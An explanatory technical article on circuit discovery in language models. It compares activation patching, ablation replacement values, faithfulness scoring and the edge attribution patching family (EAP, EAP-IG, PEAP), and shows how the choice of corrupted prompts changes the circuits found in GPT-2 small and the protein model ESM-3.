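# Finding circuits in language models with and without corrupted prompts

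## Circuits, prompt pairs and replacement values

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, and much of the work on language models consists of looking for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers usually look for a circuit by replacing a component's output with another value and measuring how much the model's output changes. Which components end up in the circuit depends a good deal on the replacement value.

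### The model as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token position from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

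The components that add to the stream are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head takes information from the stream at some token positions and adds it to the stream at another. The head "attends to" the positions it weights most heavily. An MLP works within a single position. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream at the last position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

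Because the stream is a sum, the input to any component is the sum of the outputs of all the components before it, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation. This makes the model a graph whose nodes are the components (attention heads and MLP layers) and whose edges connect one component's output to another's input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards but still used in many circuit studies, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. A circuit made of edges is more specific than one made of nodes, because it can keep a head's influence on one later component and drop its influence on another.

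A circuit is useful because it is much smaller than the model. Someone who wants to know how GPT-2 small picks a name can study two dozen heads and ignore the rest, provided that those heads are responsible for the choice. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library in which a circuit can also guide pruning, editing or selective fine-tuning of the model.

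### Indirect objects and later years

Most methods for finding circuits have been tested on a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the correct next word is "Mary". This is a clean prompt, an ordinary input on which the model shows the behaviour. Its corrupted version keeps the template but uses three unrelated names: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Researchers call these ABC prompts. The next word should still be a name, but no single name is correct because none of the three is repeated.

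The usual measure of performance is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them. They then worked out by hand a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. The circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Later researchers use manual circuits like this one as an imperfect standard for automatic methods.

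Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction Heads produce the same signal with the help of Previous Token Heads, which copy information about each token to the next position. S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject, John) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it causes the Name Mover Heads to attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. Negative Name Mover Heads make the correct answer less likely, and Backup Name Mover Heads take over the copying when the ordinary Name Movers are removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all the Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent.

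The second standard task is greater-than. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the model prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any two-digit number above 32 sensibly completes. The corrupted prompt changes the start year to 1701, which makes nearly every ending acceptable. Performance is measured by the probability difference, which is the total probability of the valid end years minus that of the invalid ones. It averages 81.7 per cent for GPT-2 small. The manual circuit consists of the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and a few attention heads. The heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs raise the probability of the years above it.

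### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a given head matters on the IOI pair. We first run the model on the ABC prompt and store every component's output. We then run it on the clean prompt, replace that one head's output with the stored one, and let everything downstream recompute. If the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John" falls sharply, the head was passing on information that differs between the two prompts and that the model uses to answer. We repeat the second run for every head. Wang and colleagues used a narrower form, path patching, in which the replaced output reaches only a chosen later component. By patching the direct path from each head to the logits, they found three Name Movers, as well as two Negative Name Movers, whose replacement raised the logit difference. Testing thousands of edges this way is slow, so later methods estimate all the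 effects at once from gradients.

The procedure can also run in the other direction, pasting clean activations into a run on the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first direction noising and the second denoising, and they stress that the two are not symmetric. Suppose a component C works if either A or B does. Noising either one alone changes nothing, because the other keeps C working, so both look dispensable, but denoising finds them. If C needs both A and B, noising finds them and denoising either one alone does not. The backup heads in IOI are an example of the either-or case. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, attribute most of what circuit methods miss to this case, because most of those methods rely on noising.

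A patching result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" against "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can locate the components that handle the person, but not those that establish that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing on both prompts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupted input largely defines the task.

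Patching heads one at a time can also miss interactions between them. For example, patching a Name Mover might move the logit difference by 0.5, but by a different amount once an S-Inhibition head has changed too. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that one-at-a-time patching cannot in general determine whether this happens, because it never tests the states in which both heads have changed independently. They ran the missing interventions on this connection in the IOI circuit and found that changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by a median of 2.62 per cent of its typical size. This is reassuring for the IOI circuit, but they regard the result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads remains unresolved.

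### Choosing the replacement value

Patching is one kind of ablation, which removes a component's contribution by substituting another value, called the replacement value. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a collection of prompts, called the reference distribution. Resample ablation uses the component's output on one other prompt, either the matched corrupted prompt, as in patching, or one drawn at random.

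Zero is the easiest replacement value to use but the hardest to justify. Later components may depend on a head's usual output as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 study of how consistent circuits are, uses zero ablation for its main experiments but acknowledges that the value is arbitrary and repeats them with means. Means and resampled values keep the model closer to its normal range of activity, but they also remove less. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that these replacements delete the information that varies across the reference distribution and preserve whatever is constant in it.

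The choice of replacement value can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose a head outputs a single number h that signals whether a name has occurred twice, and the logit difference is 1 + 0.5h. A name repeats in every clean IOI prompt, and h is 6 on all of them. On ABC prompts h averages 2, and on one particular ABC prompt it is 1.

| Replacement value | h | Logit difference | Drop |
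|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean run) | 6 | 4.0 | – |
| Zero | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Output on one ABC prompt | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Mean over ABC prompts | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean over clean prompts | 6 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The head supplies most of the logit difference according to the second row and none according to the last, although the head and the clean prompt are the same in both. An average over clean prompts contains the signal that the ablation is meant to remove. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over ABC prompts. They also averaged within each sentence template, so that the grammatical role of each position stayed fixed.

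Miller and colleagues found the same effect in a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program, which let them read off the correct circuit. One edge carried only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information but resampling leaves it intact, so the edge belongs in the circuit only under zero ablation. Three discovery algorithms that used or approximated resampling had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but all three recovered the correct circuit perfectly once it was also defined using resampling.

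In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) argue that replacing a component's output deletes its information about the input and may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. For example, a head that signals "Gary" in a sentence about John and Mary can do more harm than one that merely fails to signal "Mary". To reduce the harm from spoofing, they search for the constant replacement value that damages the model's predictions least. In GPT-2 small on IOI, the damage from this constant was, for the median component, 11.1 per cent of the damage from zero ablation and 33.0 per cent of that from the mean over clean prompts. They interpret the remainder as spoofing, which would mean that most of the importance that zero and mean ablation assign to a typical component comes from the inserted value. The ranking of components also changes.

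### Scoring a circuit

Once there is a candidate circuit, the obvious test is to keep it intact, ablate everything else, and see how much of the behaviour survives. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues do this with matched pairs. They run the clean prompt, but along every edge outside the circuit they send the source component's output from the corrupted run. With every edge in the circuit, this is an ordinary clean run. With none, it is the same as running the corrupted prompt, and the score of that empty circuit serves as the baseline. The result is a measure called faithfulness:

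Faithfulness = (circuit score − baseline score) / (full-model score − baseline score)

A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and 1 means that it matches the full model. For the manual IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues report a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 3.10. They divided 3.10 by 3.56, without subtracting a baseline, to get 87 per cent. If the empty circuit scored 0.20, faithfulness would be (3.10 − 0.20) / (3.56 − 0.20), or 0.86. A corruption that swaps the roles of John and Mary would give the wrong name the higher logit, so the baseline might be −2.00. If the circuit still scored 3.10, its faithfulness would be 5.10 / 5.56, or 0.92. In practice the circuit's score would change too, because the components outside it would hold different values.

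Faithfulness can fall below 0 or rise above 1. A circuit that keeps the Name Movers but omits the Negative Name Movers, which lower the score, might score 4.20. With the baseline at 0.20, its faithfulness is 1.19, so it does not behave like the model, whose faithfulness is 1 by definition. A circuit that keeps the negative heads but omits the helpful ones might score −0.30, below the empty circuit, which gives a faithfulness of −0.15. When Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit by ablating edges instead of nodes, at the token positions its description specifies, the median faithfulness was well above 100 per cent. Individual prompts had much more extreme values, a few of them in the tens of thousands of per cent. An average close to 1 can therefore come from a circuit that scores too high on some prompts and too low on others.

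Faithfulness is also a poor measure of what the circuit leaves out. The reverse test, a knockout, removes the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. A large loss of performance suggests that no spare copy of the mechanism remains outside the circuit. Hanna and colleagues ran both tests on the greater-than circuit. The probability difference fell only from 81.7 to 72.7 per cent when they used corrupted inputs everywhere outside the circuit, but it dropped to −36.6 per cent when they used corrupted inputs inside it and clean ones elsewhere.

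### The data a method needs

Every method needs clean prompts, a set of inputs on which the model shows the behaviour. The other requirements differ between methods and are easily confused.

Matched pairs are the most demanding option because every clean prompt needs a corrupted one, which normally has to match it token for token except at a few positions. Li and Janson point out that for some behaviours such a prompt may be hard or impossible to construct. Seth and colleagues consider pairing the practical bottleneck for ordinary data, such as a spreadsheet of questions and answers, and believe it has kept circuit discovery close to a few standard tasks. Of the 13 discovery algorithms in their library, 11 need pairs.

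The prompts in a reference distribution don't have to be paired with the clean prompts. They can be corrupted prompts, the clean prompts themselves, or unrelated text, and the invented head above shows why the choice matters. The number of prompts can matter too. Miller and colleagues found that the measured faithfulness of the IOI circuit rose steadily as they averaged over more ABC prompts.

The need for answer labels is a separate matter and depends on the performance measure. A logit difference requires a correct and an incorrect token for each prompt. Measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence require neither, because they compare the ablated model's whole output distribution with the full model's. Zero ablation scored this way therefore requires only clean prompts, though zero may not be a useful baseline.

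The two remaining algorithms in the library of Seth and colleagues, IBCircuit and CD-T, are clean-only methods, which find a circuit without corrupted prompts but still rely on a comparison. CD-T, introduced by Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, splits each activation into a part that matters for the task and a part that does not. The part that matters is often the deviation from an average over some distribution of inputs, which then serves as the reference distribution. Trusting a circuit from any method, paired or clean-only, therefore requires knowing what the method compares the model's activations with.

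## Edge attribution patching: finding circuits from prompt pairs

Edge attribution patching (EAP) compares each component's activation on a clean prompt with its activation on a matched corrupted prompt. It approximates a slower, simpler procedure that patches the edges of a model one at a time.

### Testing one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching experiments that researchers had been running by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the logits to the embeddings. At each node, it tests the incoming edges one at a time, replacing the edge's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt and rerunning the model. It then measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the resulting output distribution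 and the full model's, averaged over all the prompts. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge and leaves it corrupted in all later tests. Otherwise it keeps the edge.

On greater-than, one run kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and all 68 belong to the manual circuit. On IOI, a run kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, but none was a Negative Name Mover. To recover some of the Negative Name Movers, Conmy and colleagues had to lower the threshold until the circuit had 443 edges, which also added many heads outside the manual circuit. When they maximised the logit difference instead of minimising the KL divergence, the Negative Name Movers did not appear at any threshold. These heads lower the logit difference, so a search that maximises it discards them.

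ACDC needs one forward pass per edge. Each node connects to nearly every later node, so the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Each pass also takes longer in a larger model. The run that kept nine heads took 8 minutes on an Nvidia A100 GPU, with 50 prompts from a single template. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours, even though GPT-2 small has only 124 million parameters.

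### Estimating every edge from one gradient

EAP replaces these thousands of runs with a first-order estimate. Let M be the task metric, for example the logit difference, and let a and a′ be the activations on one edge for the clean and the corrupted prompt. Patching the edge changes the metric from M(a) to M(a′). If the metric were a straight line in the activation, the size of the change would follow from its slope at a:

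M(a′) ≈ M(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

Rearranging gives the estimated drop in the metric, which is the score of the edge:

EAP score = (a − a′) · ∇M(a)

The first factor is the difference between the two activations. The second, the gradient ∇M(a), is how steeply the metric changes with a small change in the clean run. Both are vectors, so their product is a dot product.

For an edge from component u to component v, the activation is u's output and the gradient is taken at v's input. One forward pass on each prompt gives all the activation differences, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Scoring each edge then requires only a dot product. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, average the scores over many prompt pairs, sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top k. Because they use absolute scores, edges from components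 such as the Negative Name Movers can also enter the circuit.

EAP cannot use the KL divergence between the patched and the unpatched model as its metric. This divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing is patched, so it is at its minimum on the clean run, and its gradient there is zero for every edge. EAP instead needs a metric such as the logit difference, which requires a correct and an incorrect answer for each prompt.

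EAP matched the manual circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, even though it approximated the effects of patching poorly. In a small model that completes Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found a weak correlation between EAP scores and the measured effects of patching each edge (R² = 0.27). EAP also overestimated the effects by about a factor of two. For the worst outliers, the metric changed quickly as the activation began to move towards its corrupted value and then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the total change. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept improved the match with the manual circuit, and Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP first, then ACDC.

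A match with a manual circuit is limited evidence that a circuit is faithful. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90 per cent of the nodes in the manual IOI circuit, and its faithfulness was 0. Taking the top k edges could also leave a circuit disconnected, because a head may have a high-scoring outgoing edge but no incoming edge in the circuit. Such a head receives only corrupted input and contributes nothing. They therefore built circuits backwards from the logits, adding at each step the highest-scoring edge into a node already included. This guarantees that every node has a path to the output, although some may still lack an input.

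*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to the network downstream of the patched component. The largest term that the first-order estimate omits is ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. Calculating this term takes one extra backward pass. The curvature of the component's own activation function can't be used instead, because it was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network.

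They tested the correction on heads and neurons, not edges. In GPT-2 small, one head of the IOI circuit ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the first-order estimate, and the correction moved it up to 12th. For the five components with the largest effects on IOI, the correction reduced the average error from 18 to 12 per cent of the range of true effects. Dividing the change in activation into five steps and correcting each one reduced it to 3 per cent. In Pythia-410M, a somewhat larger model, the single-step correction raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent, while the five-step version lowered it to 18 per cent. Dividing the omitted term by the first-order score indicates which scores are likely to be unreliable, so researchers can correct only those.

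Even an exact score for an edge includes the effects of other edges, because patching the connection from u to v changes v's output, which then travels along every connection out of v. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores complete paths from the embeddings to the logits. Its circuits contained 97.5 per cent of the nodes in the manual IOI circuit but only 47.6 per cent of its edges. The number of possible paths also makes the search much harder in larger models.

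### Flat gradients and EAP-IG

A first-order estimate can also miss an important edge completely. Suppose the metric is min(x, 2), where x is a single activation, so the metric rises with x up to 2 and then stays flat. If the clean activation is 3 and the corrupted one is 0, patching lowers the metric from 2 to 0. But the gradient at x = 3 is 0, so the EAP score is 3 × 0 = 0, even though the edge accounts for the whole metric.

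Integrated gradients, an older technique for finding out which inputs matter to a network, avoids this by averaging the gradient along the straight line between the two activations. Between 0 and 3 the slope is 1 for the first two thirds of the way and 0 for the last third. The average is 2/3, and the score is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is exactly the effect of patching. Hanna and colleagues combined the technique with EAP and called the result EAP-IG:

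EAP-IG score = (a − a′) · (1/m) Σ ∇M(blend k), for k = 1, …, m

In blend k, the model runs on a mixture of the two prompts' embeddings, with weight k/m on the clean prompt and the rest on the corrupted one. With m = 1, this is ordinary EAP. They use m = 5, which makes the method about five times slower. In the example, if x moves in proportion to the blend, the five steps put it at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The slope is 1 at three of these points, so the score is 3 × 3/5 = 1.8.

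| Method | Slope used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | – | 2.0 |
| EAP | 0 | 0.0 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 3/5 | 1.8 |
| EAP-IG, continuous path | 2/3 | 2.0 |
| Average of the slopes at 0 and 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 |

Zhang and Wang's single-step correction would not help here, because the second derivative at 3 is zero as well.

EAP-IG does better in this example than it would in a real model. The method interpolates the input embeddings, so an activation further up the network need not move in a straight line from a′ to a, and all the other activations change at the same time. An individual edge's score therefore need not equal its patching effect, however many steps we take. Interpolating the activations themselves is possible, but it takes more compute the deeper the model is, and Hanna and colleagues found that it worked about equally well.

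They compared EAP and EAP-IG with real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with the patching effects (above 0.8 on every task), and it tended to rank the top 50 or so edges more accurately, though its errors were not consistently smaller. Its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task. The largest difference was on subject–verb agreement, where EAP gave a low score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP. The model cannot do the task without that edge, and EAP's circuits stayed completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on real patching passed 0.8.

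EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence, because the output on a blended prompt differs from the output on the clean prompt and the gradient is no longer zero. With this metric, EAP-IG doesn't need answer labels, though it still needs prompt pairs.

Two later variants keep the activation difference but change the gradient term. EAP-GP replaces EAP-IG's straight line with a path that adapts to the model. Seth and colleagues describe a path that starts at the clean embeddings and moves at each step in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output on the corrupted prompt. This is meant to avoid stretches where the gradient is flat, and it takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG with the same number of steps. RelP, short for relevance patching, replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for distributing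 an output score backwards through the layers. Both variants still need a corrupted prompt for every clean one.

### What a pair cancels

Now let the corrupted activation in the example be 3 as well. The difference is 3 − 3 = 0, so the score is zero whatever the gradient is. EAP has correctly estimated the effect of patching, which would replace 3 with 3. Setting the edge to zero would still lower the metric from 2 to 0, but no method that compares these two prompts can detect this.

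Usually the cancellation is partial. If a = s + d and a′ = s + d′, where s is the part that both prompts produce, then a − a′ = d − d′, so s cancels. On an IOI pair, s would include whatever helps the model predict that some name comes next. Researchers often use pairs to remove this shared part and leave a circuit for choosing between the names.

It can also remove part of the algorithm, as in the compiled transformer that Miller and colleagues examined. Conmy and colleagues had this problem when they tested ACDC on two compiled transformers, one of which reverses a list. Until they randomised the position embeddings in the corrupted run, ACDC missed every component that depends only on token positions.

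### What a pair must satisfy

The two prompts need the same number of tokens, with corresponding words at the same positions, because the score subtracts activations position by position. If a replacement name takes two tokens where the original took one, every later word moves one place to the right, and the subtraction compares "store" with "the". The differences are then large but unrelated to the task. EAP-IG also blends the embeddings at each position, so misalignment distorts its gradients too. Alignment depends on the model's tokenizer as well as the text. Zhang and Wang's greater-than task requires each two-digit number to be a single token, but the tokenizer of Google's Gemma models splits "42" in two, so they had to leave out several measurements.

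The corrupted prompt must also change the answer. Otherwise the metric is about the same on both prompts, and there is little or no difference to attribute to any edge. Hanna and colleagues report GPT-2 small's scores on both sides of their pairs:

| Task | Clean prompt | Corruption | Clean score | Corrupted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends "John gave a bottle of milk to" | second "John" becomes "Sally" | 3.80 | 0.03 |
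| Capital–country | "Tirana, the capital of" | "Tirana" becomes "Brasilia" | 6.12 | −6.72 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | "1741" becomes "1701" | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "keys" becomes "key" | 0.16 | −0.16 |

The first two rows give logit differences, and the last two give probability differences. The IOI corruption removes the preference for "Mary", while the capital–country corruption replaces the preference for the original answer with an equally strong preference for another. EAP works with either type of corruption, but the choice affects which edges it finds.

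The two prompts in a pair should differ as little as possible apart from the words that determine the answer. If a greater-than pair replaced "war" with "concert" as well as changing the year, components that respond to the subject of the sentence would have different activations on the two prompts. Any that influenced the metric even slightly would receive a score, and it would be impossible to tell from the score which change had caused it. A larger difference also makes the estimate less accurate, because the leading error term in Zhang and Wang's analysis grows with the square of δ. Hanna and colleagues suggest that EAP-IG needs only five steps, where other uses of integrated gradients need 20 to 300, because the activations on the two prompts are already close.

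Finally, the model has to perform the task on the clean prompt. If GPT-2 small has no preference for "Mary", EAP can still compute the gradient of the logit difference and rank all the edges, but the ranking does not describe a mechanism for finding the right name. Hanna and colleagues had this problem on a task in which the model must name a category, such as completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems". They dropped every prompt on which GPT-2 small's probability difference was below 0.1, which left 198 prompts. A circuit found after this filtering describes only how the model behaves when it succeeds.

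### Scores at separate positions

EAP normally sums an edge's scores over all token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can distort the ranking. An edge that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another has a total of zero and drops out of the circuit, although it has a large effect at both. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. In GPT-2 small on IOI, preventing the cancellation replaced 17.1 per cent of the top 1 per cent of edges, whereas changing only the sample of prompts replaced 3.9 per cent. Ranking each edge by its strongest position instead of its total replaced 17.5 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent from changing the prompts.

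Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) gives each edge a separate score at every position. It also has to score connections between positions, which exist only inside attention heads. At the end of an IOI prompt, a head forms a query vector, compares it with a key vector at each earlier position, and copies information from the value vectors at the positions that match best. PEAP replaces one of these vectors with its corrupted version, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output.

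On the greater-than task, PEAP reached about the same faithfulness as EAP with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of the reduction arises because including an edge in a circuit without positions means including it at every position. The smaller circuit is also more useful in practice because it shows where in the sentence each step takes place.

Averaging these scores over a dataset creates a second alignment problem, because in most datasets the tenth token plays a different role in each example. The greater-than prompts avoid this because they all have the same length and structure. For other datasets, Haklay and colleagues divide the prompts into labelled spans, which they call a schema. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another are both labelled "Subject", and PEAP adds up the scores within each span before averaging over the examples. In two models and on three tasks, this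 produced circuits with a better balance between size and faithfulness than ignoring positions did. Schemas written and applied by a language model worked about as well as those made by hand. A schema only aligns examples with each other, so the two prompts in each pair still have to match token by token.

### Patching in the other direction

As described so far, EAP estimates the effect of noising, which puts corrupted activations into a clean run. To estimate the effect of denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run, we take the gradient on the corrupted prompt instead. In the min(x, 2) example, the slope at the corrupted value of 0 is 1, so the edge's estimated gain from denoising is 3 × 1 = 3, compared with a score of 0 for noising. The true gain is 2.

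Chen and colleagues explain such disagreements by treating a circuit as a combination of three kinds of logic gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER sums them. They built the gates in a toy transformer. In a simplified version, two heads each output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and a later component receives their sum x. An AND gate outputs max(x − 1, 0), an OR gate outputs min(x, 1), and an ADDER outputs x.

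| Gate | Clean output | Corrupted output | Noising one head | Denoising one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | falls by 1 | no change |
| OR | 1 | 0 | no change | rises by 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 0 | falls by 1 | rises by 1 |

The OR gate behaves like the flat metric in the earlier example, but levels off at a lower value. In the clean run, x is 2 and the slope is 0, so EAP gives both heads a score of zero. In the corrupted run, x is 0 and the slope is 1, so EAP finds both. The AND gate reverses this, and EAP finds both heads in the clean run but neither in the corrupted run.

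ACDC does a little better with an OR gate, because it tests each edge with the earlier removals still in place. Noising the first head doesn't change the output, so ACDC removes that edge. With the first head gone, noising the second lowers the output, so ACDC keeps it. The order of the search determines which head it keeps. The resulting circuit can be perfectly faithful, since an OR gate needs only one input. But it isn't complete, because the discarded head maintains the model's performance when the circuit is knocked out.

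Chen and colleagues therefore ran each method in both directions. An edge that appears only under noising belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only under denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears under both belongs to an ADDER. When they sorted the edges ACDC found for IOI this way, the AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. For example, the Induction Heads needed input from both Duplicate Token Heads and Previous Token Heads. The OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several Induction Heads that feed one S-Inhibition Head, as one would expect if those heads back each other up.

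Edges can be sorted wrongly because real components respond by degrees rather than switching fully on or off, and because whether an edge appears in a circuit depends on how many edges the researcher keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues keep the two circuits equal in size. This gave acceptable results in their tests, but individual labels may still be wrong.

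To find a single circuit with all three gates, they add the two scores. For EAP, this means multiplying the activation difference by the sum of the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues had already tried the same formula, apart from a factor of two, as a simple baseline for EAP-IG, and it did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. The toy gates show a possible reason. The slopes at the two ends are 0 and 1 for an OR gate and 1 and 0 for an AND gate, so their average is 1/2 in both cases and no head scores zero. EAP-IG also gives 1/2 if both heads' outputs grow in proportion as the prompts blend, because the slope is then 1 for half the path. Part of EAP-IG's advantage over EAP may therefore come from combining the two directions rather than from estimating noising more closely.

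In GPT-2 small, removing the combined circuits damaged performance more than removing noising circuits of the same size, across three tasks and sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. The difference was largest for EAP. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. On IOI with 1,000 edges, two noising circuits from ACDC differed by about 22 more edges on average than two combined circuits did. Faithfulness clearly improved only for EAP, which misses OR gates. It stayed about the same for ACDC because one edge of each OR gate was already enough.

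## How paired circuits change with the choice of data

EAP-IG can score an edge only if its activation differs between the clean and the corrupted prompt, so the circuit it finds depends on the data as well as the model. The researcher decides what to corrupt, how to word the clean prompts and how many to use. Changing any of these can change the circuit, sometimes because the method is noisy and sometimes because the model handles the new prompts differently.

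### What a corruption isolates

The effect of the corruption is easiest to see with multiple-choice questions. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. One of its prompts asks what is true of a type-Ia supernova and lists four options labelled A to D. The corrupted version replaces the question (the stem) with "Which is the most possible answer?" and keeps the options. Comparing the two prompts cancels whatever the model computes from the options and labels alone, leaving the computation that relates the question to the options, including any recall of facts about supernovae.

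Wu and Barez contrast this with the multiple-choice pairs in the MIB benchmark, which they say keep the question and options but change the labels, for example from A, B, C and D to 1, 2, 3 and 4. The same option is correct in both prompts, so the model's knowledge of supernovae cancels. They argue that a circuit from these pairs consists mainly of edges that match an option to its label. Such a circuit could be perfectly faithful without showing how the model recalls facts about astronomy. They base this argument on how the pairs are built, and it follows from the subtraction in the EAP score. Measuring how much the two circuits differ would require running both corruptions on the same questions.

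### Four ways to corrupt a protein repeat

In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) did run several corruptions on the same data, and the choice of corruption mattered less. They studied ESM-3, a protein language model whose tokens are amino acids. Proteins often contain the same stretch twice, sometimes with small differences between the copies. When the researchers mask one amino acid in one copy, ESM-3 can usually fill it in from the matching position in the other. They scored attention heads and MLPs with a version of EAP-IG for nodes, using the log probability of the correct amino acid as the metric.

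Every corruption left the copy with the mask alone and changed the other one, which the model has to read from. In this example the masked copy is RLRHQLSFYG_PFALG and the correct answer is V:

| Corruption | The other copy | Letter at the matching position |
|---|---|---|
| None | KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG | V |
| Replace all with similar amino acids | RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA | I |
| Replace half with dissimilar ones | KLRHQDWPDGRWPALI | R |
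| Shuffle the order | QLFHYGARFLKLSAVG | K |
| Mask everything | (16 masks) | none |

"Similar" here means the substitution with the highest score in BLOSUM62, a standard table based on how often amino acids replace each other in evolution. All four corruptions hurt the model's predictions much more than the same change to a control stretch elsewhere in the protein. Corrupting only a fifth of the copy had a weaker effect, so Pomerants and colleagues left that version out of the circuit comparison.

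Corrupting the copy with similar amino acids gave the smallest circuits. These needed about 14 per cent of the model's components to reach a faithfulness of 85 per cent when the two copies were identical, and about 17 per cent (on average 158 heads and 46 MLPs) when the copies differed. The other corruptions generally needed more, although replacing half the copy with dissimilar amino acids did about as well on identical copies. The small circuits lay largely inside the larger ones and stayed about as faithful with replacement values from the other corruptions. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the corruption affects the circuit's size more than its mechanism.

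The circuits probably differ in size because a similar amino acid has much the same chemistry as the original, so replacing one with the other causes little change in the activations of components that respond to chemical type. A mask or an implausible amino acid changes those activations too. The cross-corruption test of faithfulness is better evidence for a shared mechanism than the overlap is, because a large circuit will contain much of a small one partly by chance, and two circuits can share the same heads but connect them differently.

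The two studies don't conflict. All four protein corruptions remove the same information, which amino acid is at the matching position, whereas replacing the stem removes different information from relabelling the options. A closer parallel in ESM-3, which none of the four corruptions provides, would be to keep the matching amino acid and change only its neighbours, since the model could be using them to line up the two copies.

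The strength of a corruption can matter even when its type stays the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) corrupted prompts for GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the token embeddings, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between them was most variable at about 0.2. The four protein corruptions had comparable effects on the model's predictions, which may partly explain why their circuits agreed.

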